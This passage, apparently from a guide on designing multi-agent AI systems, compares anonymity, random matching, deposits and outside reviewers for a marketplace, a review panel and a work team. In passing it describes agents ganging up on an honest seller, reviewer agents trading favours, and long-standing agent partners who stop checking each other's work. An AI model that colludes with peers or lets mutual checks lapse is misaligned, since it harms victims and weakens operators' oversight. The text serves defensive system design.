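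The result also depends on whose losses count. If each attack takes $200 from the victim and gives $50 to each of three attackers, the market as a whole loses only $50. If the operator counts only that net loss, even the measure with scores and contracts would cost $150 a day more than it saved. An operator that wants to protect victims should count their full loss. It may also want to give that loss extra weight if one attack can put a seller out of business, since thirty lost deals spread over hundreds of traders are easier to bear.

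To estimate the figures, the operator can add two test sellers to saved histories and run them with and without the measure. One seller cheats its customers, while the other is honest but stands out, for instance because it is poor. A good measure reduces attacks on the honest seller and still lets buyers avoid the cheat. If buyers stop attacking the honest seller but also stop avoiding the cheat, the measure has removed their defence against cheating.

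### A marketplace, a review panel and a work team

How much cooperation there is to lose depends on what the agents do together. The following choices are a starting point for testing.

| | Marketplace | Review panel | Work team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | New each round, with score bands | Hidden, with a new label for each case | Permanent |
| Partners | Buyers choose from shuffled lists | Drawn by lot for each case | Permanent, with outside checkers |
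| Models | Mixed, with limits on similar models | Mixed | Chosen for the task |
| Memory | Own dealings, without names | Nothing from earlier cases | Shared project log |
| Other protection | Deposits and standard contracts | Separate votes before discussion | No power to remove or penalise peers |

In a marketplace, agents mostly need to know whether a deal is safe, and a deposit or contract can often assure them of this without identifying the other party. Random matching makes sense only for interchangeable goods, because a buyer who needs a particular part cannot accept a random seller.

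Useful cooperation matters least in a review panel, because the panel's value comes from independent judgement. Reviewers who return favours or remember one another's past votes make the panel worse. Anonymity prevents reviewers from giving more weight to a colleague who is usually right, but the operator can apply such weights when it counts the votes. If reviewers discuss a case after voting, they need a common label for the applicant, which the operator can discard when the case closes.

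A work team loses the most from anonymity and random matching, because its members have to know who wrote which part, who is waiting for it and what the group decided last week. New names or partners in the middle of a project would disrupt the work. The operator can still hide which model each member runs on. It can also reduce the harm that members can do to one another, for example by keeping for itself the power to remove an agent or cut its budget. Long-standing partners may stop checking each other's work, as Cahyono's agents did, so an outside reviewer should check it, preferably one the operator picks at random and the team cannot identify.
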